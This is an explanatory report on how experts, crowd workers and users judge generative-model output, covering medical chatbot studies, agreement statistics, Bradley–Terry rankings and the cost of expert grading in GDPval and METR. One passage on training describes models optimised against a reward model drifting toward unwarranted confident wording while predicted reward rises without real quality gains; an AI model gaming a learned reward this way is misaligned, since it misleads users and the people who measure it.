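# Expert and Crowdsourced Human Feedback on Generative Models: Cost, Error, Coverage and Audience Preference

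## Who judges generated content, and how judgements become scores

Human feedback on generative models is people's judgements of the text, images, code and other output that the models produce. Developers and researchers use it to compare models and to train new ones. They collect it from subject specialists, from paid workers on online platforms who have no special training, and from users. Specialists are scarce and expensive. The other groups are easier to reach, but they miss errors that a specialist would catch, and they may want different things from the output. Much of the research in this field is about how far these cheaper judgements can replace those of specialists.

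Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a treatment. A doctor, a paid online rater and the patient may all rate the answer "4 out of 5" and mean something different by it. The doctor checks whether the answer is correct and whether it could hurt anybody. The online rater cannot check that, and judges whether it reads like sound advice. The patient wants to know what to do next and whether to worry.

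Published experiments come close to this case but do not exactly reproduce it. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, took 4,257 written consultations between Chinese cancer patients and their oncologists, had GPT-4 answer the same messages, and showed both sets of replies to three other oncologists and 20 patients in treatment. On messages that called for a treatment decision, the oncologists found 97% of the chatbot's replies fully accurate, compared with 98% of the doctors'. The patients found 51% of the chatbot's replies at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 93% of the doctors'. Empathy was the only quality that both panels rated on the same scale, and they disagreed about which replies showed more of it. The oncologists rated 47% of the chatbot's replies and 30% of the doctors' as great or excellent,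 while the patients gave those ratings to 17% and 70%.

That reversal is unusual. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* found that chatbots matched or beat doctors on expressed empathy in every study but one, whether patients, clinicians or third parties did the rating. The 20 patients also had not asked the questions they were judging. Such stand-ins are common in research on AI empathy, as *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* points out, so studies often lack ratings from the people who asked the questions.

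In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians graded 150 answers by GPT-3 and put 44% of them in a low-accuracy group, meaning that most of the verdicts on each answer were "maybe" or worse. Online participants then judged a sample without knowing who had written each answer. They called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, compared with 81% of the answers written by doctors. GPT-3 is long obsolete, and current models make fewer crude mistakes, but online raters probably still miss errors because a fluent answer gives a layperson no sign that it is wrong.

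*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) found, with newer models, that five physicians saw clear differences between three chatbots, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. But the physicians' form covered accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, while the laypeople's covered trust, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the people and how much from the forms.

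### What "expert" runs together

An evaluation's target is the judgement it is meant to estimate, such as whether a medical answer is correct or whether it reassures a patient. Nobody can say who judges better until the target is specified.

An expert rater is a person with professional training or long practice in the subject of the output. A non-expert rater has neither and usually finds the work through an online platform. Crowdsourcing means collecting judgements over the internet from many non-expert raters, paid or volunteer. A label is one recorded judgement by one rater.

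In a user study, members of the intended audience use or judge the output under set conditions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to work out what was wrong in invented medical scenarios. Three models of the GPT-4o generation, given the full scenario, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted those same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and a control group that mostly used internet search or its own knowledge did better. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out needed information. Doctors grading the models' answers to the full scenarios would have missed this. Such studies are the exception. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, cite a 2015 count in which about three quarters of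 published text-generation systems were evaluated by judging the text by itself, without measuring its effect on people doing a task.

People use the word "expert" to cover knowledge of the subject, training as a rater, and sometimes membership of the audience. A person can easily have one without the others. When a model replies to a cancer patient, for example, an oncologist knows the medicine but may never have used a scoring guide, and a full-time rater knows the guide but not oncology. The patient may know neither, but only the patient can report whether the reply was reassuring.

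Subject knowledge also matters more for some judgements than for others. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about medicines, evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level all preferred the doctors' answer in at least 97% of 70 cases. The choice was probably easy, given such a large margin. The evaluators differed more in spotting factual errors, which the beginner found in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. Detection therefore did not rise steadily with experience.

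Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend training raters for the task with practice rounds, short sessions and clear instructions. They also warn against defining vague concepts too tightly, because rigid rules keep raters from applying the everyday understanding they are meant to supply.

### From judgements to scores

Raters mostly judge outputs in one of three ways. On a rating scale, they give each output a number, and the model's score is the average. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, describes these ratings as easy to use but unstable. It explains that people find it hard to reduce a complex text to one number, and that the number may not distinguish outputs of similar quality. Ratings also depend on which other texts the raters see. Reiter (2023), in *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?*,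 describes an experiment in which therapists and laypeople rated replies that real therapists had given to clients. Both groups rated the same human replies lower when they appeared alongside GPT-3's texts than alongside GPT-2's weaker ones, and the laypeople's ratings changed more.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs and picks the better one instead of giving a numerical score. This is easier than scoring, but it doesn't show what was wrong with the losing output. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, has four buttons for this comparison: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad.

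The most detailed method of judging is a rubric, or list of criteria. Experts write down what a good answer to a particular question must contain, and a person or a model grader (a language model that does the scoring) marks each point as met or not met. A rule then turns the marks into a score. On HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, strength on one criterion can make up for failure on another. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases with 30 criteria each, gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten. Choosing the rule is also a medical judgement, because it determines how bad a half-complete answer is considered to be.

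The simplest summary of pairwise comparisons is the win rate, wins divided by comparisons. Its weakness is that a win over a poor model counts as much as a win over a strong one, which is why *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a translation benchmark, reports a Bradley–Terry score beside it. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the method to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry's formal treatment in 1952. Each model gets a positive strength, and its chance of beating another is its share of their combined strength:

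P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Here a and b are the strengths of models A and B. If raters prefer A in 75 of 100 comparisons, then a / (a + b) = 0.75, and a is three times b. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 3 and 1 fit the votes as well as 300 and 100. Neither pair measures whether A is any good. On the Elo scale used in chess, a threefold ratio is a gap of about 191 points.

The formula is useful when there are too many models for raters to compare every pair; with only two, it adds nothing to the win rate. Suppose B beats a third model, C, in 60 of 100 comparisons. Then b is 1.5 times c and a is 4.5 times c, so A should beat C about 82% of the time (4.5 / 5.5), even though nobody has compared them. The formula can also be extended to include corrections. *DSArena* (2026), a leaderboard for AI systems that analyse data, uses a version that corrects for raters' habit of favouring an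 answer because of its position.

A ranking of this kind can mislead in two ways that matter for mixed groups of raters. Preferences may be circular, as in rock–paper–scissors, in which case no set of strengths reproduces the votes. The votes may also come from people who want different things. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) takes up a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that when preferences depend on something the method does not observe, it ranks options by their average chance of winning, without accounting for how much is at stake for each voter. For example, if 60 laypeople slightly prefer answer A for its tone, and 40 doctors strongly prefer B because A gives a dangerous dose, A ranks higher.

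### Agreement, and why it is not accuracy

Before trusting a set of labels, researchers usually check whether the raters agree. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who tick boxes at random will also agree now and then. Kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Take two raters who each mark 100 answers as acceptable or not:

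| | Rater 2: acceptable | Rater 2: not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: acceptable | 82 | 8 |
| Rater 1: not acceptable | 8 | 2 |

The two raters agree on 84 of the 100 answers. Each accepts 90% of the answers, so they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% by chance alone. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, which is barely above chance. If each had accepted half the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

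The effect appears in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), where physicians agreed on 80% to 89% of the answers from five models, while kappa was between 0.56 and 0.66. The gap between agreement and kappa was widest for two small models that got most questions wrong. This simple version of kappa, Cohen's kappa, is for two raters. For larger groups, Kraus and Kroll recommend Fleiss' kappa when everyone sees every item and Krippendorff's alpha when not everyone does.

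Experts often disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a given criterion, and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in the labels, so individual strictness or leniency mattered little. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the rest came from the particular case or chance. Missing context and ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas real medical uncertainty had no effect. Clearer cases would therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, but wording and context explained only about 3% of its variance.

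Kappa measures how well raters agree with one another, so a high kappa doesn't guarantee that their judgements are accurate against the target. Two raters who both take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge can reach a kappa of 1 while approving every confident mistake. Kraus and Kroll recount a UCLA project that sorted television programmes by violence, using rules designed to produce high agreement. The coders agreed, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The online participants in the GPT-3 experiment also mostly agreed with one another. If 87% call a doubtful answer valid, two of them picked at random will give the same verdict about 77% of the time.

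Doctors can share a bias as well. When Shekar and colleagues had three physicians rate answers whose source they knew, the AI's answers scored significantly lower than the doctors' on accuracy and completeness. Six other physicians rated the answers without knowing the source, and their ratings showed no significant difference. Because the two groups were different people, knowing the source may not fully explain the gap, but ratings from a panel that knows which answers came from a machine are doubtful as ground truth.

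### The same labels measure models and train them

Labels can be used to score models or to train them, and labelling errors have different effects in each case. When labels are used for scoring, random errors make the score less precise, but collecting more labels reduces this effect. An error that most raters share biases the score in one direction, which may make the ranking wrong but doesn't change the models themselves.

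In training, developers commonly fit a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers a rater would prefer, and then adjust the language model until its answers receive high predicted rewards. Fang and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry formula can also be used here, with individual answers in place of whole models. If raters tend to prefer confident wording, training will produce more of it, even where confidence is unwarranted. The predicted reward can then keep rising while the quality it was supposed to track does not improve. In practice, using preferences to rank models is hard to separate from using them for training. LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena, tells visitors that their preferences have "already changed how models are trained".

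The people who judge generated content have changed with the technology. Early evaluations relied on small panels, such as the assessors who marked machine-written summaries for the Document Understanding Conference in 2004. Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small paid tasks, in 2005, and researchers could soon buy labels by the thousand. For a while, using laypeople instead of experts seemed to make little difference. Reiter recalls a 2009 evaluation of weather forecasts in which the two groups gave much the same results. In the later therapy experiment, the correlation between laypeople's and therapists' ratings was 0.74 for GPT-2's texts and 0.44 for GPT-3's, perhaps because the remaining faults had become subtler. Chatbot Arena opened to the public in May 2023. It had 240,000 votes when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described it in *Chatbot Arena*, and more than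 three million by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Meanwhile, developers went back to specialists, in much larger numbers than the early panels had used. HealthBench alone drew on 262 physicians, and by 2025 firms such as Mercor and Surge AI were recruiting doctors, lawyers and programmers to write criteria and grade answers at professional rates.

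## What an expert judgement costs, and why the bill grows

Professional rates are only one part of what an expert evaluation costs. The bill is a product of six numbers:

cost = models × tasks × samples per task × raters per sample × hours per judgement × hourly pay

Models answer the same request differently each time, so evaluators often collect several outputs, called samples, per task. Suppose a hospital tests one chatbot on 100 questions, and two doctors each spend six minutes on every answer. At $150 an hour, their 20 hours cost $3,000. If the hospital then tests five chatbots and collects three answers to each question from each chatbot, the doctors need 300 hours, which cost $45,000 at the same hourly rate.

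The formula leaves out the work of writing the tasks and of finding and training the raters. Evaluators pay for most of that once, however many models they test.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI published in September 2025, tests models on professional work from 44 mostly digital occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Professionals wrote the tasks, basing them on their own jobs. They had 14 years' experience on average and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable that a professional made for it, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI released 220, five for each occupation.

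To grade a model, other experts from the same occupation compared its deliverable with the professional's, both unlabelled. OpenAI took three samples from each model on each of the 220 tasks and had three experts grade each sample, which makes 220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work for one person.

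The price depends on the wage. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, assumed $150 an hour for skilled technical work when comparing human and AI costs. At that rate, and counting one hour per comparison, GDPval costs $297,000 for one model and about $2.1 million for the seven that OpenAI tested. One model would cost $99,000 at $50 an hour and $792,000 at $400. The hours are also uncertain. One hour is slightly too low, but graders could rank more than two deliverables at a sitting, and the true total is smaller if they read the request and its files once for several models.

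Preparing the tasks also took work. At seven hours each, the 220 human deliverables represent 1,540 hours, though OpenAI may not have paid for all of those hours, since the experts drew on work from their jobs. Experts also reviewed each task five times on average before OpenAI used it.

Patwardhan and colleagues list cost as a limitation of GDPval, which they say is particularly expensive to run because it uses industry experts. They therefore trained a model grader to make the same comparisons and opened it to the public. The grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. This five-point gap is larger than it looks, because with only two possible verdicts, chance agreement would be about 50%, which puts the experts about 21 points above chance and the grader about 16. The two percentages also don't show whether the grader's extra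 disagreements are scattered or all go the same way. If they all go the same way, adding more tasks would not correct them. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for human experts, whom they still recommend.

### Why each factor rises

The number of models matters most when evaluators compare every model with every other. For M models, that takes M(M − 1)/2 pairings, which is 21 for seven models, 190 for 20 and 4,950 for 100. OpenAI instead compared each model only with the human deliverable. For seven models, that took seven pairings and about 13,900 hours, whereas comparing the models with each other would have taken 21 pairings and about 41,600 hours. An eighth model would add one pairing to OpenAI's design and seven to the full comparison. A Bradley–Terry ranking requires a number of pairings somewhere between the two, because it can estimate the results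 of pairings that nobody judged.

Once most models beat the human deliverable nearly every time, their win rates are all close to 100%, and a fixed human opponent no longer distinguishes between them. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that a strong model could then replace the human. This keeps the test useful, but every model still of interest needs a new round of comparisons against the new opponent.

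New versions have a similar effect. A label describes one output, so when a developer updates a model, the old labels describe a product that people may no longer be able to use. Settings also add to the number of models. OpenAI ran o3 and GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, so they count as six models in the cost formula instead of two. Instructions matter too, since a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files for errors and bad formatting raised its win rate by five percentage points. METR warns on its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that because of limited capacity it may measure some models late and skip others.

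Covering more fields takes more tasks. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by the recruiting firm Mercor, maps 29 benchmarks onto US government lists of occupations and their tasks. Only 208 of 923 occupations have a task with at least five benchmark prompts, including 12 of 89 in healthcare. Mercor sells expert work and has an interest in showing gaps, and many of the remaining occupations are manual jobs that a chatbot cannot do. Still, grading five tasks for each of the 923 occupations the way OpenAI graded GDPval would take about 41,500 hours per model.

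Extra samples help when a model's answers vary between attempts, and extra raters help when experts disagree. GDPval's experts disagreed on 29% of comparisons, so one expert's verdict on a single deliverable is weak evidence about it.

The time an expert needs for each judgement depends mainly on the length of the output and how much else the expert has to read. A GDPval task can include up to 17 reference files in the released set and 38 in the full set. To check whether a financial model is right, an expert has to open the files and follow the calculations. As generative models take on longer work, each judgement will probably take longer, except where a program can check the result.

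### Pay and supply in 2026

In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). These rates are near the top of a very wide range. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, uses public listings to calculate each recruiting platform's median advertised rate by field. The table shows the lowest and highest of these medians in early December 2026, and what GDPval's 1,980 hours would cost at each.

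| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median | 1,980 hours at those rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 | $73,000 to $356,000 |
| Law | $20 | $141 | $40,000 to $279,000 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | $36,000 to $356,000 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 | $59,000 to $218,000 |

Some of the spread comes from hiring in different countries. But among roles open to US residents, the highest median for law, medicine and finance together was 12.5 times the lowest, $300 against $24. Platforms probably also define "expert" differently: "medicine and nursing" could cover a surgeon and a nursing assistant. A buyer who pays $37 an hour may therefore get a different kind of judgement from one who pays $180. The figures are advertised pay, and a client must also cover the platform's margin.

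Many such people are available. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Lora Kelley's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026). That is about $133 per person per day, which would buy an hour and twenty minutes of work at $100 an hour, so most of them must work part-time or for low pay. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) describes the contracts as part-time and gives the example of a San Francisco hospital doctor who works ten hours a week. If the average rate were $100 an hour, Mercor's payments would buy about 280,000 hours a week, enough to grade 140 models on GDPval.

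An aggregate like that can hide shortages in particular fields, since spare accountants can't judge a paper on superconductors. The best-paid experts are also hard to hire at any rate an evaluator is likely to offer. The most that US law firms bill for an associate's time is approaching $2,500 an hour, according to Law360's *Associate Rates Hit $2,500 Per Hour, Outpacing Partner Hikes*. The associate receives only part of that, but few firms would release such a lawyer to grade chatbots for $400. The lawyers who do the grading may be just as good at it, but they are not a random sample of the profession, and an evaluation that reports what "lawyers" think of a model should take that into account.

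### When the tasks get longer

METR's experience shows how quickly the hours can grow. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model succeeds at in half its attempts. METR pays skilled people to do each task and times them to establish its length. These baselines aren't judgements of a model's output, but they require the same kind of people, and their cost rises directly with the length of the task.

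The tasks behind METR's first results mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), and by February 2026 models succeeded on almost all of even an expanded set. A METR researcher, giving a personal view, estimated that two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours, not counting task design, and could easily cost more than a million dollars. That implies pay of over $310 an hour. An older advertisement, METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour, so the same hours would cost between $320,000 and $800,000. A million dollars is plausible if some attempts fail and need repeating, or if people who can finish a 32-hour task charge more.

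Tasks of 32 hours would also soon be too easy for leading models. On METR's original plot of time horizons, the length of task that these models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, the length would grow eightfold in a year, and tasks as hard for the new models as 32-hour tasks are for current ones would take a person 256 hours. Two baselines for each of 50 such tasks would take 25,600 hours, so METR would probably need a different measure well before then.

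Judging finished work takes less time than doing it, which limits the cost of expert judgement. GDPval's experts needed a little over an hour to compare deliverables that took seven hours to make. Nobody knows whether that ratio holds for work that takes a person several weeks. If it did, judging a 256-hour project once would take about 40 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. Some of METR's new tasks are open-ended, with no answer that a program could check. Newsroom America describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs, considering none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. People still do better than models on tasks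 like these, and skilled people are needed to mark them.

A nearly saturated test is also less precise, because only the few tasks that models still fail can distinguish the strongest models. Small choices in the analysis then have large effects. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting a single modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

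Having few baselines also adds uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to account for how roughly a few attempts show the time a task takes people. The uncertainty margins around models' time horizons grew by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So the existing baselines may be good enough to estimate how fast models are improving, but not how long a task a particular model can handle.

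### Does expert evaluation scale?

People often say that expert evaluation "does not scale". Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some qualities of an output, such as whether a dose is safe, need an expert to judge them.
2. An expert takes about as long over the thousandth judgement as over the first.
3. The number of judgements needed rises as models produce more work for more people.
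4. The number of available expert hours cannot rise as fast.
5. So experts will judge a shrinking share of what models produce.

Medicine offers good evidence that experts are needed, since laypeople there accepted most of the chatbot answers that physicians had marked down. Practice may slightly reduce the time per judgement, but outputs are getting longer, so that time is more likely to rise overall. The claim that more output needs more judgements is the weak step in the argument that costs will grow.

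A statistician would object that precision depends on the size of the sample, and hardly at all on the size of what it comes from. Pollsters rely on this when they question about as many people in a large country as in a small one. If experts prefer a model's answers about half the time, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

where n is the number of independent judgements. About 385 judgements give a margin of five percentage points, whether the model has written a million answers or a trillion. Experts could judge a smaller share of the output every year and lose no precision, provided that the sample is random and the question stays the same. The argument's conclusion may well be true, then, without being a reason for concern.

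The objection is correct about a single average. The savings in practice depend on the margin people need and the number of separate averages they want.

The margin shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it from 5 points to 2.5 takes four times as many judgements, about 1,540. The margin also has to be smaller than the difference between the models. About 100 judgements are enough to distinguish a 60% win rate from an even split, but a 52% win rate takes about 2,400, and leading models are often that close. Checking for rare failures can take even more judgements. To be 95% confident that a model gives dangerous advice less than once in 1,000 answers, experts would have to read about 3,000 answers and find no dangerous advice.

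Several judgements of the same task are worth less than the same number spread over different tasks, because the model may simply be good or bad at that task. GDPval's agreement figure allows a rough estimate of how much less. Assume that there are no ties and that the model and the professional each win half the time. Then 71% agreement gives a kappa of 0.42, and in this simple case kappa is also the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from the work being compared. The remaining 58% comes from which expert happens to be judging, and only that part shrinks when more experts judge the same work. With k verdicts on each of T tasks,

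margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 × (kappa + (1 − kappa) / k) / T)

The table applies this to GDPval and to some alternatives, at $150 an hour.

| Tasks | Verdicts per task | Margin (percentage points) | Hours per model | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 1 | 6.6 | 220 | $33,000 |
| 220 (GDPval's design) | 9 | 4.6 | 1,980 | $297,000 |
| 880 | 9 | 2.3 | 7,920 | $1,188,000 |
| 1,320 | 1 | 2.7 | 1,320 | $198,000 |

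Nine verdicts per task cost nine times as much as one and narrow the margin by only two points. This calculation assumes that a model's three samples on a task are equally good. If they vary a lot, GDPval's margin could be as low as 3 points, which is still wider than the one in the last row. OpenAI already had 1,320 tasks in its full set, so a single verdict on each would have given a more precise score in two thirds of the grading hours, but without showing how often experts agree. For ranking models alone, new tasks are usually a better use of money than more graders. Going from 220 tasks to 880 at seven hours each takes another 4,620 hours before any grading starts, although the tasks can be reused for every later model.

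The number of separate averages affects the cost even more. GDPval's margin of 4.6 points applies to the average over all 44 occupations. A nurse who wants to know how well a model does at nursing has only five tasks to go by, which gives a margin of about 30 points by the same formula. To get a margin of 4.6 points for each occupation, OpenAI would need 220 tasks in each, equivalent to running the whole evaluation 44 times. That would take about 87,000 hours, or $13 million, per model. If OpenAI also wanted separate results in three languages for four versions a year, it would need about a million hours, or $157 million.

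Evaluators can buy fewer judgements than this. A margin of 10 points would be enough for many decisions, and needs about 47 tasks per occupation instead of 220. Results from one occupation can also help estimate results for similar ones, and statistical methods can combine a few expert labels with many cheap ones. But any such saving depends on an assumption, for example that a model that does well in English also does well in Swahili, and experts have to test that assumption at least once.

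The number of expert judgements needed depends mainly on how many separate questions people want answered, and little on how much output a model produces. Each field, language, user group and version that somebody wants a separate answer about needs its own sample, and those categories multiply.

### Money, people and time

None of this is much money for a large AI developer. Mercor pays out $4 million a day, so it spends the cost of grading one model on GDPval in less than two hours, and the cost of the $13 million version in a little over three days. Most of that money buys training data, but the AI companies that are Mercor's customers could clearly afford to pay for evaluation on the same scale.

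Other groups could not afford this. A university department that wanted to repeat GDPval for one new model would need about $300,000, and the same amount again for the next version. It would also be competing for experts with the developers whose models it was testing. This can make evaluation less independent, because the organisations best able to pay for expert judgement are the ones selling the models.

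Paying for more experts can speed up grading, but not a baseline. GDPval's design calls for 45 comparisons per model in each occupation, or 315 for seven models. If three experts in an occupation shared them and each worked ten hours a week, as the San Francisco doctor does, they would need ten and a half weeks. By then more than half of the four-month doubling period on METR's original plot would have passed. OpenAI could shorten the wait without adding grading hours by hiring 30 experts per occupation, if 30 qualified people were available and passed the interview and the quiz. For a baseline, one person has to do the whole 32-hour task, which takes more than three weeks at ten hours a week, however many other people METR hires.

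Sometimes the people exist but won't do the work a study needs. METR ran trials to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, then found that its method had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or held back particular jobs, because they expected AI to speed the work up. The data therefore lacked the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial showed. Many developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once, so the time each task took was no longer a useful measure. Higher pay might persuade some developers to work without AI for a while, but it would not restore the way of working the trial was designed to measure.

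## Random error: how many non-experts equal one expert

Online raters charge much less than specialists, so an evaluator can buy several of their labels for the price of one expert's. The substitution argument is the claim that this is a good trade. It has four premises:

1. Each question put to the raters has one right answer.
2. Each non-expert is right more often than wrong.
3. The raters' errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.
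4. Enough non-experts to match one expert still cost less than the expert.

The first three assumptions often fail. Readers may want different things, raters may be careless or dishonest, and many raters may share a misconception. If all three hold, however, every error is random, and the argument depends only on how many non-experts it takes to match one expert and what they charge.

### Majority votes and the break-even price

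In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how adding voters affects the accuracy of a majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes his theorem as the first and simplest of its kind. It applies to independent voters choosing between two options. If each voter is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows, but adding voters makes the majority less accurate if each is right less than half the time.

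Take three raters who are each right 70% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, because any one of the three could be the one who errs. The majority is therefore right 78% of the time. For an odd number n of raters with accuracy p, the general formula is

P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from (n + 1)/2 to n

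where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i raters are right. Five raters reach 84%, seven reach 87% and nine reach 90%, so each extra pair adds less than the one before. If the raters are right only 60% of the time, seven of them reach just 71%, and it takes 41 to pass 90%. What matters is how far each rater is from a coin toss. Halving that distance, from 20 points to 10, makes the necessary panel roughly four times as large.

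Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour, a non-expert charges $15, and both take the same time to make a judgement. The expert's fee would pay for 6.7 non-experts. A panel with an even number of members can tie, so the largest useful panel that costs less than the expert has five members.

Whether five non-experts are enough depends on how accurate the expert is, since experts make random errors too. GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If each comparison had a right answer and the experts erred independently, each would be right about 82% of the time, because two such experts would both be right or both be wrong in 0.824² + 0.176² = 71% of cases. The table shows the smallest panel that matches an expert at that accuracy and at two higher accuracies, along with the panel's hourly cost.

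| Expert's accuracy | Non-experts right 60% of the time | Right 70% of the time | Right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 21 ($315) | 5 ($75) | 3 ($45) |
| 90% | 41 ($615) | 9 ($135) | 5 ($75) |
| 95% | 67 ($1,005) | 15 ($225) | 7 ($105) |

At these prices, the crowd is cheaper than the expert in only three of the nine cases. Raising the raters' accuracy from 60% to 70% cuts the crowd's cost by about three quarters, while halving their wage cuts it by only half. An evaluator should therefore measure how often non-experts are right on the task at hand before comparing prices. On an hour-long comparison of two legal briefs, a layperson may do little better than guess, and then no realistic wage makes the crowd cheaper. Speed also affects the cost, since $100 pays for only three non-experts if they take twice as long as the expert.

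### The experiments behind the claim

The idea that a few non-experts can match an expert comes largely from *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008). Snow and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers five language tasks that experts had already labelled, and collected ten labels for each item. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

In the best-known task, workers read 100 news headlines and scored each from 0 to 100 for six emotions, and from −100 to 100 for how negative or positive it was. Six experts had scored the same headlines. Snow and colleagues measured the correlation between each person's scores and the average of the other experts' scores, where 1 is a perfect match. Across the six emotions, a single expert averaged 0.58 and a single non-expert 0.42. When the researchers averaged several workers' scores, they needed four workers, on average, to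 match one expert. The number varied by emotion, from two for anger, disgust and sadness to seven for joy and nine for surprise. For fear, even ten workers fell just short, at 0.69 against the expert's 0.71.

The results for the other tasks, with ten workers per item, were also good:

| Task | Ten non-experts | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how similar two words are | 0.952 correlation with the reference scores | 0.958 in an earlier study |
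| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 89.7% correct | Experts agree on 91% to 96% |
| Say which of two events came first | 94% correct | No expert figure for this version |
| Choose the meaning of "president" in a paragraph | 99.4% correct | Best automatic system: 98% |

For "president", the workers' majority vote differed from the expert label in only one of 177 examples. The workers voted nine to one against that label, which turned out to be wrong.

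These tasks are unusually favorable to the argument that non-experts can replace experts, because the workers already had the skills they needed. Anybody who reads English can tell a head of state from a company president. The emotion result is also partly due to a weak benchmark. A single expert's judgments correlated at only 0.58 with those of other experts, so they were noisy, and the average of several experts would have been harder to match.

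Snow and colleagues also trained simple programs to predict the emotional scores of new headlines. On five of the seven scales, a program trained on one non-expert label per headline did better than a program trained on one expert's labels. The researchers suggested that each expert has a consistent bias, while the non-expert labels came from many people whose biases partly cancelled out.

The same year, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) asked in *Get Another Label?* when another label on an old example is worth more than a label on a new one. They took 12 data sets with known answers, flipped some of the labels at random to imitate unreliable raters, and trained classifiers on the result. On the mushroom data set, relabelling old examples helped more than adding new ones when raters were right 60% of the time and 100 examples were already labelled, but new examples helped more when raters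 were right 80% of the time and only 50 were labelled. When preparing a new example cost three times as much as a label and raters were right 60% of the time, buying five labels per example beat buying one on 11 of the 12 data sets and tied on the other.

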